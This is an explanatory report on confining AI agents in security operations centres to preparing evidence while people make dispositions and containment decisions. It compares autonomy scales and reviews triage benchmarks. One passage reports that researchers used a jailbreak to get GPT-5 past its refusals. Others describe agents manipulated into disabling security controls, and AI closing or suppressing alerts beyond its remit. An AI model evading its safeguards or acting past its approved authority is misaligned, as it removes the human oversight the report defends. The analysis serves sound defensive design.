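# Limiting AI to preparation in security operations while people decide dispositions and containment

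## How security operations work and what an autonomy ceiling limits

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its work starts with alerts, which are notices of possible attacks from detection tools. Many SOCs now use AI to collect evidence about an alert, summarise the case and propose a response. Some organisations set a preparation-only ceiling, which limits the AI to preparation, meaning work that informs a decision without making it or changing anything in the environment. A person decides what the alert was and what happens to it (its disposition). A person also decides on containment, meaning any action that stops an attack from spreading, such as disabling an account or cutting a computer off the network. Other organisations set limits action by action, or let the AI contain fast attacks before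 anyone has looked.

The pressure to delegate comes largely from the volume of alerts. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Most alerts are false alarms, harmless activity that looks like an attack. The paper gives their share as "as much as 80%" in one passage, 90% in another and "up to 99%" in a third, each based on different sources, so none of these numbers deserves much weight on its own.

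### One alert from detection to closure

Suppose an employee in the finance department signs in at the office at 9:10, and at 9:40 someone signs in to the same account from another continent. The identity system, which checks passwords and opens sessions, logs both events. SOCs typically copy such logs into a security information and event management (SIEM) system, a central store that analysts can search and that runs detection rules on incoming data. One rule compares the distance between two sign-ins with the time between them. It raises an alert here because nobody could travel that far in 30 minutes.

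An analyst first triages the alert, deciding whether it needs further work and how urgently. In the staffing model that Mohsin and colleagues describe, Tier 1 does this triage. Tier 2 investigates further and carries out containment, Tier 3 does forensics and hunts for attackers that no alert has revealed, and Tier 4 handles policy and risk.

The alert proves little so far, because the company's own remote-access service may have routed the employee's traffic through a foreign data centre while the employee stayed in the building. So the analyst gathers evidence, which counts as preparation whether a person or an AI does it. She searches the logs for the device behind the second sign-in, checks whether it passed the second authentication factor, and looks at what the session did next. A new rule that forwards the employee's mail to an outside address would be a bad sign. She also examines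 the employee's laptop through its endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on each machine, records what programs do and can isolate the machine from the network. She may also phone the employee.

The analyst then decides the disposition. If the foreign address belongs to the company's remote-access service, she closes the alert as a false alarm. If an unknown device passed the second factor and set up mail forwarding, she escalates the case as an attack. Closing a real attack as harmless (a missed attack) changes nothing on the network, but it removes the case from the queue, and it may well never be looked at again. A preparation-only ceiling therefore covers dispositions as well as containment, even though a disposition is only an entry in a record.

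Containment is more noticeable to other employees. Someone disables the account and ends its open sessions, because an attacker who is already signed in may otherwise keep access for a while after the account is disabled. Someone may also isolate the laptop. If the sign-in was innocent, these steps immediately disrupt the finance department's work, perhaps on payroll day. To close the case, the team removes the forwarding rule, gives the employee a new password, records what happened, and adjusts the detection rule if it misfired.

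### Scripted playbooks and AI agents

Software handled parts of this sequence long before language models arrived. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run playbooks, which are written sequences of steps with conditions attached. The playbook's author chooses every branch in advance. A playbook for the finance employee's alert might look up the foreign address in a list of the company's own exit points, close the alert if it finds a match, and otherwise disable the account and open a ticket.

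With an AI agent, by contrast, someone gives a language model a goal, such as finding out whether the sign-in was legitimate, and tools for searching logs and querying endpoints. The model runs a query and uses the result to choose the next one. After finding the forwarding rule, it might search for other mailboxes that forward to the same outside address, even though no script includes that step. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means nobody can list in advance what the agent will do.

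Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, uses terms from robotics to distinguish automation, which executes predefined tasks, from autonomy, which adapts to situations that the designers never programmed. His examples come from security testing rather than defence. A traditional scanner crawls a website and flags whatever matches a known pattern, whereas an agent picks out the parts of the application that look promising and writes its own attack against them.

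People confuse his sense of "autonomy" with another one. By his definition, the playbook above has no autonomy, yet it closes alerts and disables accounts without asking anyone, which is what people worry about when they discuss how much autonomy to give a machine. An autonomy ceiling limits autonomy in this second sense, independence from human approval. A ceiling on the AI therefore doesn't change the organisation's existing playbooks. A SOC can coherently let a script isolate laptops while confining its AI agent to preparation, because people could read and test every branch of the script before switching it on. But if the agent may start that script at will, it is no longer confined to preparation, because it can use the script to carry out containment.

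Product labels are a poor guide to either sense. Mayoral-Vilches discusses XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). Its maker advertised it as "fully autonomous", but the company's own security team reviewed its findings before submitting them to HackerOne, a platform that pays for reports of flaws. He worries that a buyer who believes the label will cut oversight where the product still depends on it. A buyer learns more by asking who decides each action and who carries it out.

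### Authority, autonomy and the ceiling

Those questions concern two separate properties of a system, its authority and its autonomy. Authority is what the system may do, such as read sign-in logs or disable an account. Autonomy is how independently it may do it. An agent that searches logs all night unprompted, and can do nothing else, has narrow authority and high autonomy. If an agent can disable any account in the company, but only after an analyst clicks a button, it has broad authority and low autonomy.

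Neither property determines the risk alone. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argues that a system acting independently within set boundaries poses a very different risk when its actions are minor and easy to reverse than when it moves money or runs code in production. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and offers his scheme for comment, not as a finished standard. For the finance employee's account, a rule that the AI may work independently is too vague unless it specifies whether the AI may read the mailbox or lock its owner out.

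An autonomy ceiling is the highest level of independence that a system may have for a given kind of action, whatever level it uses today. For example, a SOC might set its ceiling for disabling accounts at "the AI executes after approval" but limit a new agent to written proposals for three months. The SOC can later move the agent up to the ceiling as part of ordinary operations, but someone more senior should decide whether to raise the ceiling itself.

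Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, assigns each class of security action a "maximum permissible" level of autonomy. AI may enrich, de-duplicate and rank alerts at the highest level. The framework also allows AI to go beyond preparation, since it may isolate a production machine without individual approval if the organisation has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise, a person must approve the isolation.

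He also splits "the human" into three roles, which is useful because discussions of oversight tend to blur them:

- The operator performs or approves individual actions. In the sign-in case this is the analyst.
- The supervisor watches actions that the AI takes within limits set in advance, can veto or halt them, and checks a sample afterwards.
- The accountable owner sets policy on how far each kind of action may go and answers for the outcome at every level, including the levels at which no operator is involved.

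Ghanem wants the accountable owner to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. Under a preparation-only ceiling, operators do most of the daily work, but the owner controls the ceiling. Analysts have no authority to lift it, even when their queues are long.

### Where the scales come from

The idea of automating different parts of a job to different degrees is much older than AI agents. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each stage can have its own degree of automation.

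The sign-in alert fits this division closely. Pulling the logs is acquisition, and working out that the device is unknown is analysis. Choosing to escalate the case and disable the account is decision, and disabling it is execution. A preparation-only ceiling therefore allows any level of automation in the first two stages but only a low level in the last two. Parasuraman and colleagues caution that automation changes people's work rather than just replacing part of it. An analyst who receives a finished summary is doing a different job from one who pulled the logs herself, even if both formally make the final decision.

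The 2000 paper also reused a ten-level scale that Sheridan had devised with William Verplank in the 1970s. SOCs today have trouble with the distinction between levels 4 and 5 of that scale. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it executes that suggestion if the human approves.

Recent authors, including Mohsin and colleagues and Reavis, have mostly adapted SAE J3016, the engineering standard for driving automation. It runs from Level 0 (the driver does everything) to Level 5 (the car needs no driver). Ghanem instead adapts the 2000 model, using only its decision and execution stages. His numbers therefore measure only the part of the job that a preparation-only ceiling restricts, not how much of the evidence gathering the machine did.

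Mohsin and colleagues go further than a list of levels and propose a formula for autonomy, $A$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T)$$

Here $C$ is the complexity of the task, $R$ its risk and $T$ the trust that analysts place in the system, all between 0 and 1, and the two $\lambda$ terms are weights. Human involvement is $H = 1 - A$. For example, suppose that disabling an executive's account has complexity 0.6 and maximum risk, and that both weights are one half. With trust at 0.4, autonomy is 0.52, which is Level 2 on the paper's scale. If trust rises to 0.9 after the system performs well for a while, autonomy rises to 0.92, which is Level 4, close to full independence, even though the action is as risky as before.

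So the formula has no ceiling. As trust approaches 1, autonomy approaches 1 for every action, however dangerous. The paper says that high risk constrains autonomy, which is true below full trust, but the constraint weakens as the track record improves. Anyone who wants a ceiling has to add a separate maximum on autonomy that applies at every level of trust. The second equation is also hard to reconcile with the four-stage model, because it treats human involvement as a single quantity that shrinks whenever the machine does more. In the sign-in case, though, the AI could gather all the evidence while the analyst still made the whole decision.

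### Two readings of "preparation only"

"The AI prepares and a person decides" can describe two arrangements. On the strict reading, a person also performs every action. The AI writes that an account looks compromised and recommends disabling it, and the analyst, if she agrees, disables it in the identity system under her own login. On the other reading, called approve-to-execute, the AI prepares a specific action, the analyst approves it, and the AI carries it out. The analyst makes the decision in both cases, but only the strict reading fully confines the AI to preparation, because under approve-to-execute the AI itself changes the environment by disabling the account.

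The published scales put the two readings at different levels, but the level numbers vary from one scale to another. The table matches the scales' levels by who decides and who acts.

| Arrangement | Mohsin and colleagues | Ghanem | Reavis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does the work; AI at most supplies information | Level 0 (no AI) | L0 | Part of Level 0 |
| **Strict:** AI proposes; a person decides and performs every action | Level 1, roughly | L1 | Level 0 |
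| **Approve-to-execute:** AI performs each action after a person approves it | Level 2, for critical actions only | L2 | Level 1 |
| A person approves a whole plan; AI carries out the steps | No separate level | No separate level | Level 2 |
| AI acts alone within set limits; people supervise or take the exceptions | Level 3 | L3 | Level 3 |
| AI acts alone across a broad range; people monitor or audit | Level 4 | L4 | Level 4 |
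| AI sets its own goals | No level | No level | Level 5 |

Ghanem uses "Level 1" to mean that the machine proposes an action and a person carries it out, while Reavis uses it to mean that the machine acts once a person has approved. If a policy caps the AI at Level 1 without naming the scale, one engineer could withhold the permission to disable accounts and another could grant it, each with a published source for support.

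The fit with Mohsin and colleagues' scale is looser. Level 1 leaves decisions with analysts, but in the examples analysts approve recommended actions, and it isn't always clear who then carries them out. Level 2 is a more serious mismatch. Its heading describes AI acting with human approval, yet in the worked example a SOAR platform isolates ordinary computers by itself and waits for confirmation only when the target is a critical server or a privileged account. In the alert workflow, systems at Levels 2 and 3 also dismiss false alarms automatically, so the AI makes those dispositions. Analysts are supposed to stay "in the loop" on dismissed alerts, but they would be auditing decisions the system had already made. An organisation that wants a person to make every disposition and containment decision, on either reading, should not assume that specifying "Level 2" on this scale will ensure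 it.

"Human in the loop" is also unclear as a policy term. Ghanem uses it only when a person approves each action, and calls supervision within preset limits "on the loop". He thinks most disputes about human oversight are about which of these arrangements people mean. Mohsin and colleagues describe their Level 2 as "on the loop", while Ghanem describes his L2 as "in the loop".

Under the strict reading, the AI does not need access rights to disable accounts, so a mistaken or manipulated agent can write a bad recommendation but cannot lock anyone out by itself. Under approve-to-execute, the AI or a tool acting on its behalf has those rights, and the approval step has to stop a bad proposal before it disables an account. In exchange, approve-to-execute saves time. When an intruder is already reading the finance employee's mail, clicking to approve is faster than opening a second console and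 finding the right account.

Approval can also involve different amounts of human judgment. Ghanem's L2 requires the approver to see the evidence and the machine's uncertainty, and to form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. A screen that shows only "Disable account?" above a green button meets the ordinary definition of approve-to-execute but not Ghanem's. Bulk approval is even further from his definition. An analyst who accepts forty proposed closures with one click, or who approves "contain this incident" and lets the AI choose which accounts and machines to act on, has approved a batch or a plan. Reavis makes this a separate level, one above approval of each action.

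## Sorting actions into preparation, disposition and containment

Searching a log is clearly preparation and disabling an account is clearly containment, but a SOC also merges alerts, reorders queues, hides noisy detections and messages employees. Whoever sets the ceiling has to place these actions too. Four questions settle most cases:

1. Does the action change anything outside the case record, such as an account, a computer, a mailbox or a detection rule? If so, it isn't preparation. It is containment if its purpose is to stop an attack from spreading.
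2. Does it settle what happens to a case? Imagine that nobody touches the alert again. If the action would leave it closed, hidden or escalated, the action is a disposition, whatever the product's menu calls it.
3. Does it reach anyone outside the SOC? If so, a person should send it.
4. Can the AI itself undo every change it makes? The answer doesn't move an action across the line, but it matters once an organisation considers letting the AI do more.

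An action is preparation if the answer to each of the first three questions is "no". The AI may therefore add notes or a proposed verdict to the case record, as long as it does not change the field that closes or escalates the case.

Read-only access doesn't guarantee that an AI only does preparation, though it would be a simpler rule. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype triage agent that may take only read-only actions, yet outputs "escalate" or "close" for every alert. The agent is preparing if an analyst treats this output as advice, but it is making dispositions if a ticketing system acts on the word "close". The test used six synthetic alerts, and the agent caught one attack that a set of fixed rules missed, which is far too little evidence to show that its closures are safe.

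Some evidence gathering also fails the third question. Uploading a suspicious attachment to a public scanning service is a routine way to learn about it, but the file may contain company data that other users of the service may be able to see.

### Five classes of action and the undo test

People disagree about what counts as reversible, so the fourth question needs a stricter test. It helps to sort actions into five classes:

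- Read: query logs, tickets or mailboxes.
- Write: change something that the AI can put back by itself.
- Send: communicate with anyone outside the team that runs the agent.
- Spend: commit money, paid credits or computing quota.
- Delete: remove or destroy something that returns only from a saved copy or by rebuilding it.

An action is a write if the AI could reverse every change the action makes in the system it acts on, working in that same system with the permissions it already has. Otherwise, the action is a delete. Restoring from a backup doesn't count as reversing a change, because somebody had to save the copy beforehand.

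Isolating a computer counts as a write, because the AI can reconnect it from the same console. Quarantining a file counts as a delete, because the file leaves its folder and can be restored only from the quarantine store, which typically discards its contents after a set period. Stopping a process is also a delete, since restarting the program doesn't restore what was in its memory, which may be the only evidence of what the attacker did.

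An action's class does not indicate its blast radius, which is how much damage a mistake would do. Wrongly isolating a payroll server is a write, and it could stop a company from paying its staff. Few people may notice if one file on one laptop is wrongly quarantined, even though that is a delete. An organisation that relaxes its ceiling action by action has to consider blast radius separately.

A safeguard does not change an action's class. Quarantine should not be classed as a write just because the store keeps a copy. The store may be misconfigured or may already have discarded the file, and then the AI has destroyed something under a permission labelled "write". Otherwise, any team could relabel a dangerous action by attaching a backup to it. Safeguards can still justify giving the AI more independence, as tested restoration does in Ghanem's rule for isolating production machines.

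The second question separates preparation from disposition, which the five classes don't do. For example, correcting a typo in a ticket and closing the ticket are both writes that the AI could reverse in a second.

### Common actions and where they fall

The table applies the four questions to sixteen actions under a preparation-only ceiling.

| Action | Class | Side of the line | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
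| Search sign-in logs and endpoint records | Read | Preparation | It changes nothing, though wide access can expose private data |
| Summarise a case or propose a verdict | Write | Preparation | The case stays open until a person decides |
| Draft a message to an employee | Write | Preparation | Nobody receives it until a person sends it |
| Link alerts about the same event, leaving each open | Write | Preparation | A person still decides every alert |
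| Rank alerts in a queue that the team clears | Write | Preparation | The order affects only the waiting time |
| Rank alerts in a queue that the team can't clear | Write | Disposition, in effect | Nobody looks at the bottom of the queue |
| Close an alert as a false alarm | Write | Disposition | The alert leaves the queue |
| Escalate an alert as an attack | Write | Disposition | It records a verdict and commits other people's time |
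| Suppress future alerts that match a pattern | Write | Disposition, in advance | It settles alerts that nobody has seen |
| Disable an account | Write | Containment | It locks someone out |
| Isolate a computer | Write | Containment | It interrupts whatever the machine was doing |
| Block an outside address | Write | Containment | It may cut off a legitimate service |
| Quarantine a file or stop a process | Delete | Containment | It may break a program or destroy evidence |
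| Upload a file to a public scanning service | Send | Person decides | Company data leaves the company |
| Hire an outside response firm | Spend and send | Person decides | It commits money and discloses the incident |
| Turn off a security control | Write | Reserved to people | It removes protection or evidence |

Frameworks that set limits action by action allow AI to do more than prepare. Mohsin and colleagues give blocking a known malicious address an autonomy of 0.8 to 1.0 on their scale, close to full independence. Ghanem would let the AI block an address without individual approval if the block expires automatically. Both positions are defensible, but they are exceptions to a preparation-only ceiling, and an organisation that adopts one should record it as an exception rather than hide it by calling the block "preparation".

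### Merging duplicates

Two tools often report the same event. Linking their alerts saves an analyst from investigating it twice, and is harmless if both alerts stay visible. Merging alerts that are merely similar is risky. Suppose an analyst closed Monday's alert on the finance employee's account because the traffic came from the company's remote-access service. On Tuesday, an intruder triggers a similar alert. If the AI merges it into Monday's closed case, it applies the old verdict to an alert that no person has judged.

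The same problem arises with larger groups. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews DeepCASE, which groups events with similar histories so that analysts can label each group instead of each event. It reportedly reduces workload by about 90%. A person supplies every label, but the software's grouping determines how many alerts each label covers. A cautious rule is to let the AI merge only alerts that share an exact identifier for the same event, and never into a closed case.

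### Ranking and the bottom of the queue

Ghanem gives enrichment, de-duplication and ranking full autonomy because none of them acts on the environment, and he asks for an "audit of ranking drift" as the control. His argument is persuasive for enrichment but harder to apply to ranking, because the order of alerts can affect which ones analysts investigate. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2025) notes that overwhelmed analysts can often investigate only a limited number.

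Ndichu and colleagues define a filter as a function that gives each alert a "binary disposition", either pass or suppress. They define ranking separately, as an ordering that should catch as many threats as possible within the analysts' time. But if the analysts have time for only $K$ alerts, a ranking is also a filter:

$$f(a) = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } \operatorname{position}(a) \le K \\ \text{suppress} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

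Based on the figures for received and ignored alerts that Mohsin and colleagues cite, $K$ is about 1,480 a day. An AI that orders such a queue chooses which roughly 3,000 alerts a day nobody will read, even though it has no permission to close any. People then make only a third of the dispositions, even if the organisation's policy requires them to make every one.

This objection has good replies. A low-ranked alert stays open, so an analyst can still find it by sorting the queue another way or when later evidence connects it to an attack. Without AI, the team would still need some way to choose the 3,000. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts skim by severity or write blanket suppression rules, and that earlier SOC surveys find ranking by severity alone inadequate. An AI ranking may well miss fewer attacks than the method it replaces.

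But Ghanem's criteria don't support full autonomy for ranking alerts when the queue overflows. They require an action to have low consequences, fast automatic undo, an independent check on whether it was right, and little exposure to manipulation. An attack at the bottom of an unread queue can have severe consequences. The AI can reorder the queue instantly, but it can't take back the hours the attacker has had. No independent check exists unless someone investigates low-ranked alerts. Attackers also choose many of the details the ranking relies on, such as file names and email wording. Ghanem's assignment rule limits an action to advisory status if it is hard to verify and either has high consequences or is exposed to an adversary, which arguably describes ranking in an overflowing queue.

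An audit of drift doesn't fully answer the objection either. Drift detectors, as Ndichu and colleagues describe them, check whether a model's predictions change over time. A model that has ranked one type of attack at the bottom since its first day shows no drift. Someone has to investigate a sample of low-ranked alerts to find such an error.

A person can decide which kinds of alert an analyst must read, however low the AI ranks them, and how many alerts may go unread. Asking a person to approve each alert's position would be impractical, and Ghanem is right that bulk approvals become rubber-stamping. Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision, and an accountable owner could set a maximum for it. If the team clears its queue, ranking is preparation, and the AI can reasonably do it with full autonomy. If the team doesn't,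 the owner should treat the unread alerts as dispositions and take responsibility for them.

### Suppressing future alerts

Unlike closing a single alert, adding a suppression rule decides every future case that matches it. The rule may be sensible when someone writes it but wrong two years later.

In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not raise an alert. A program that compared successive versions found that 1,642 of 8,234 revisions added exclusions and 304 removed them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only coverage of an attack technique.

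One rule in the study detects programs that load a Windows library for managing backup snapshots, as ransomware does just before it encrypts files. The rule accumulated 27 exclusions, of which 24 remained and three had only been replaced by different spellings. One set of exclusions covers everything in the Program Files folders. Users are supposed to replace this placeholder with the exact applications they run, according to a comment in the rule, but it had not changed in three and a half years.

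One explanation, which Dhananjeyan and U suggest but didn't test directly, is that analysts review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing, so nothing prompts anyone to reconsider the exclusion. Attackers can also exploit the gaps that exclusions leave. Of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, 64.1% would cover a program with no special privileges if its author chose the right file name.

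People wrote these exclusions in a shared repository, so the study did not test whether an AI would choose worse ones. It does show that suppression tends to be permanent even when careful maintainers do it. An AI that could write exclusions every night would add them faster, and there is no reason to think anyone would remove them faster. The AI can propose an exclusion, but a person should approve it and give it an expiry date.

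A product update can also introduce suppression. Neowin's *Microsoft Defender XDR now automatically tunes low-severity alerts* (2026) reports that Microsoft turned on automatic tuning after a period in which administrators could review the rules and opt out. In an organisation where nobody reviewed the rules, software began handling some alerts that the ceiling may have assigned to people.

### Closing "obvious" false alarms

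Automatically closing alerts is the most tempting exception to limiting AI to preparation, and products already offer it. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* decides whether an alert is malicious or a false alarm without step-by-step human input. Microsoft says it classifies and resolves alerts about phishing, identity and cloud systems. Microsoft justifies using it for phishing by the volume of harmless reports. It says that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails users report are harmless, and the agent resolves those reports itself.

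Some buyers are more cautious. In *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*, Asplund interviewed a security chief whose company keeps people in charge of critical decisions. *Selective Autonomy for SOC Operations*, Sacra's summary of that interview, says the agent flags duplicates and suggests closures, and people validate each suggestion. The company is considering letting the agent take "low risk" actions on its own, such as closing duplicates and false alarms. The summary also says that a bad closure means a missed attack, so the "low risk" label is questionable.

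The difficulty is that calling a case "obvious" already decides its disposition. Salesforce leaves its agent's low-confidence cases to people and moves high-confidence cases faster, with spot checks on the automated outcomes. Routing by confidence lets people catch errors in cases the AI is unsure about, but only a spot check can catch an error the AI makes with high confidence.

Many alerts are also harder to judge than they first appear. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that environment. An analyst can dismiss them only after checking local context. Dhananjeyan and U cite one SOC where benign triggers made up 49% of alerts.

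That SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to real attacks. Ndichu and colleagues say that a filter in a production system is typically allowed to suppress up to 2% of real attacks. At that limit, the SOC would lose a real alert about every four days at the highest volume and every three weeks at the lowest. An attack often raises several alerts, so a lost alert does not always mean a missed attack, but an owner who authorises automatic closure should expect some losses.

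Closing an alert can also affect other cases. Microsoft says that classifying alerts helps train its endpoint product to show fewer false ones. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system called AACT that learns to close harmless alerts by imitating analysts, so it could also learn their mistakes. Reopening the original alert wouldn't by itself correct what the software had learned.

In a preparation-only SOC, people can avoid closing the same harmless event thousands of times by writing an exact condition for closing it into a playbook. The person who approves the condition makes the disposition in advance. This is a form of suppression, so the condition needs an expiry date for the same reason an exclusion does.

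### Decisions reserved to people

Some decisions should stay with people even in organisations that let the AI contain attacks by itself. Ghanem's list of these decisions includes incident sign-off, disabling a control, accepting residual risk (the risk that remains after the safeguards), retraining or replacing a model, and changing the limits on the AI.

Signing off an incident means declaring that the attacker is gone. If the AI both collected the evidence and signed off, an error in the evidence would pass straight into the conclusion.

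Attackers try to disable controls such as logging and endpoint protection. If an agent can disable these controls, an attacker who manipulates the agent can use it to disable them.

Changing a detection threshold alters what the SOC will notice from then on. In the sign-in example, someone could raise the travel speed that triggers the rule until it hardly ever fires. Ghanem treats any action that touches detection thresholds as highly exposed to adversaries. Such changes can look trivial. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure DLP Alert Triage Agent* explains that security teams can tell an agent for data-leak alerts, in ordinary language, to lower the priority of alerts with certain file types. The agent turns the instruction into logic that it applies to all future alerts. A person has made that decision, but a junior analyst who types the instruction may not have the authority to make it.

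Accepting remaining risk means deciding that the organisation can tolerate a possible loss. An AI can set out the options and their costs, but only the accountable owner can answer for the choice.

Notifying customers, regulators or the press isn't on Ghanem's list, but it belongs with these decisions because nobody can take back a message once someone has read it. A premature notice may give the wrong cause or reveal to the intruder what the team knows. The AI can draft the notice and prepare the supporting facts.

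### The sign-in alert, step by step

The finance employee's alert is a realistic candidate for AI. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told interviewers that the company already used a language-model application to triage such alerts. The strict reading of a preparation-only ceiling divides the work as follows.

| Step | Who does it |
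|---|---|
| Search the sign-in logs and check the device and second factor | AI |
| Compare the foreign address with the company's own exit points | AI |
| Look for mail-forwarding rules and other activity in the session | AI |
| Summarise the evidence and propose a verdict | AI |
| Phone the employee | Person, using questions the AI drafted |
| Decide whether it is a false alarm or an attack | Person |
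| Disable the account and end its sessions | Person |
| Isolate the laptop | Person |
| Turn off the forwarding rule and issue a new password | Person |
| Draft the incident record | AI |
| Sign off the incident | Person |
| Propose a change to the detection rule | AI |
| Approve or reject that change | Person |

The person phones the employee to ask whether the sign-in was genuine, rather than having the AI send a message. If the account is compromised, the intruder may read the message first and may even answer it.

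Turning off the forwarding rule is better than deleting it. The rule contains the outside address that the attacker used, and an investigator may want to search for that address in other mailboxes.

Analysts should also review the proposed change to the detection rule more carefully than they usually do at the end of a case. Suppose the alert was false because the remote-access service routed the employee's connection through a foreign data centre. The AI might propose excluding the data centre's whole address range. If the data centre rents servers to the public, an intruder could rent one and sign in from an excluded address. The analyst should approve excluding only the few addresses that belong to the company's service.

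## Checking how reliable the AI's preparation and proposed verdicts are

An AI limited to preparation can't lock anyone out, but the analyst still bases her decision on the material it gives her. The AI may miss evidence that matters, misstate the evidence in its summary, or propose the wrong disposition. In the finance employee's case, it might never look for mail-forwarding rules, might find one and describe it as an ordinary inbox rule, or might report the rule accurately and still propose closing the alert. A good score on one of these tasks is little evidence of reliability on the other two, so a buyer needs to know which of them a test measured.

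Researchers have tested how well AI gathers evidence and proposes dispositions, mostly on simulated attacks, but have rarely tested its summaries. The newest commercial models in the main benchmarks date from late 2025, so the scores probably understate what the best current models can do.

### Finding the evidence

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) tested evidence gathering directly in *ExCyTIn-Bench*. The team, most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated eight multi-stage attacks on a fictional company and kept the logs, which fill 57 database tables. In each of the 589 test questions, the agent gets one alert and some context, and has to find a particular fact elsewhere in the attack, such as the identifier of a compromised account. It writes its own database queries without being told how the tables are laid out.

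A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains facts from earlier in the chain of evidence. The fact just before the answer earns 0.4, the one before that earns 0.16, and so on. The average score is therefore not the percentage of questions the agent got right. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 0.293, so scores roughly doubled in a year and a half.

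In a test with GPT-4o, Wu and colleagues also varied which logs the agent could search. It scored 0.260 with all the logs, 0.213 without the alert tables, and 0.459 with only the alert tables. Part of this gap arises because the researchers built the questions from those tables. But the gap also suggests that an AI investigator depends heavily on the detection rules that ran before it, and that it will do worse against an intruder who set off few of them.

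Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on longer investigations in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. They wrote 229 questions about 25 incidents from platforms that train junior analysts, and gave the models the usual forensic tools. The best model answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents. When the evidence was a copy of a computer's memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered about 87% of the questions in easy cases and 33% in hard ones.

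GPT-5 refused some of the work as a violation of its usage policy, and the researchers got it through every case only by using a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety rules. A SOC can't sensibly depend on a jailbreak. If a model refuses to examine a piece of malware, the analyst needs to know that the case file has a gap.

Both benchmarks give the agent more help than a real alert does, because their questions indicate what to look for. An agent that is asked whether the logs show port scanning (probing a machine for open services) will check for port scanning. Neither measures whether an agent given only an alert would collect everything the analyst needs.

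Some benchmarks don't require any searching. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises the well-known CyberSOCEval suite for reducing much of an analyst's work to multiple-choice questions. A model can do well on those without finding anything in raw logs. A vendor that quotes such a score has therefore shown that its model understands security material, which is easier than investigating. In the *OrgForge-IT* test, agents read 51 days of synthetic logs through a seven-day window and have no answers to choose from.

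None of these benchmarks scores the summary an analyst would read. A SOC can test the AI's summaries on old cases by having an analyst trace each sentence to a log entry and then list what the summary left out. Finding omissions takes longer because the analyst has to investigate the case independently.

### Proposing a disposition

The most detailed test of proposed dispositions is ALERT-BENCH, from *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs, and chose to escalate or dismiss it. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack. The main comparison tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with five common ways of organising an agent's work.

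All five agents missed a large share of the attack alerts. The simplest, which made up to three searches and then answered, did best but still dismissed 91 of the 225 (40.4%). The worst dismissed 70.2%. More computation didn't help. Running three investigations and taking a majority vote used more than five times as much text processing as the simplest agent and missed 31 more attack alerts.

The researchers then designed a system in which one agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third judges between them. The system can dismiss an alert only if it finds positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing the alert. With the same model and alerts, it missed 7 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms, at about $0.11 per alert.

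This is a large improvement, but the sample was easier to classify than it appears. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than the three-agent system. The agents didn't know this about the rules, so their errors still count. But the benchmark is a weak test of the harder job of separating harmless from malicious alerts when the same rule produces both.

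The overall figure also hides differences between types of attack:

| Activity behind the alert | Attack alerts | Missed by the simplest agent | Missed by the three-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the addresses of pages on a web server | 126 | 40 | 2 |
| Scanning a WordPress site for weaknesses | 94 | 47 | 1 |
| Scanning for services, or gaining administrator rights | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 225 | 91 | 7 |

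The researchers themselves say that five alerts are too few to support a conclusion. Still, an intruder who has gained administrator rights is a much more serious problem than one guessing web addresses, and a buyer can learn almost nothing from a 3.1% miss rate about how the system handles the more serious case.

In a second scenario, which included password cracking and data theft, the three-agent system missed one of about 20 attack alerts among 337. This is somewhat reassuring, but the recording came from the same family of datasets, so a test on a real company's logs would be more informative.

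The choice of model mattered at least as much as the design. On a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, the same three-agent system caught 5 attacks with Llama 3.1 8B and 50 with Qwen3.5 9B, a model of similar size. With Gemma4 31B, it caught all 54 but raised about 31 false alarms. A vendor's results therefore apply only to the model used in the test.

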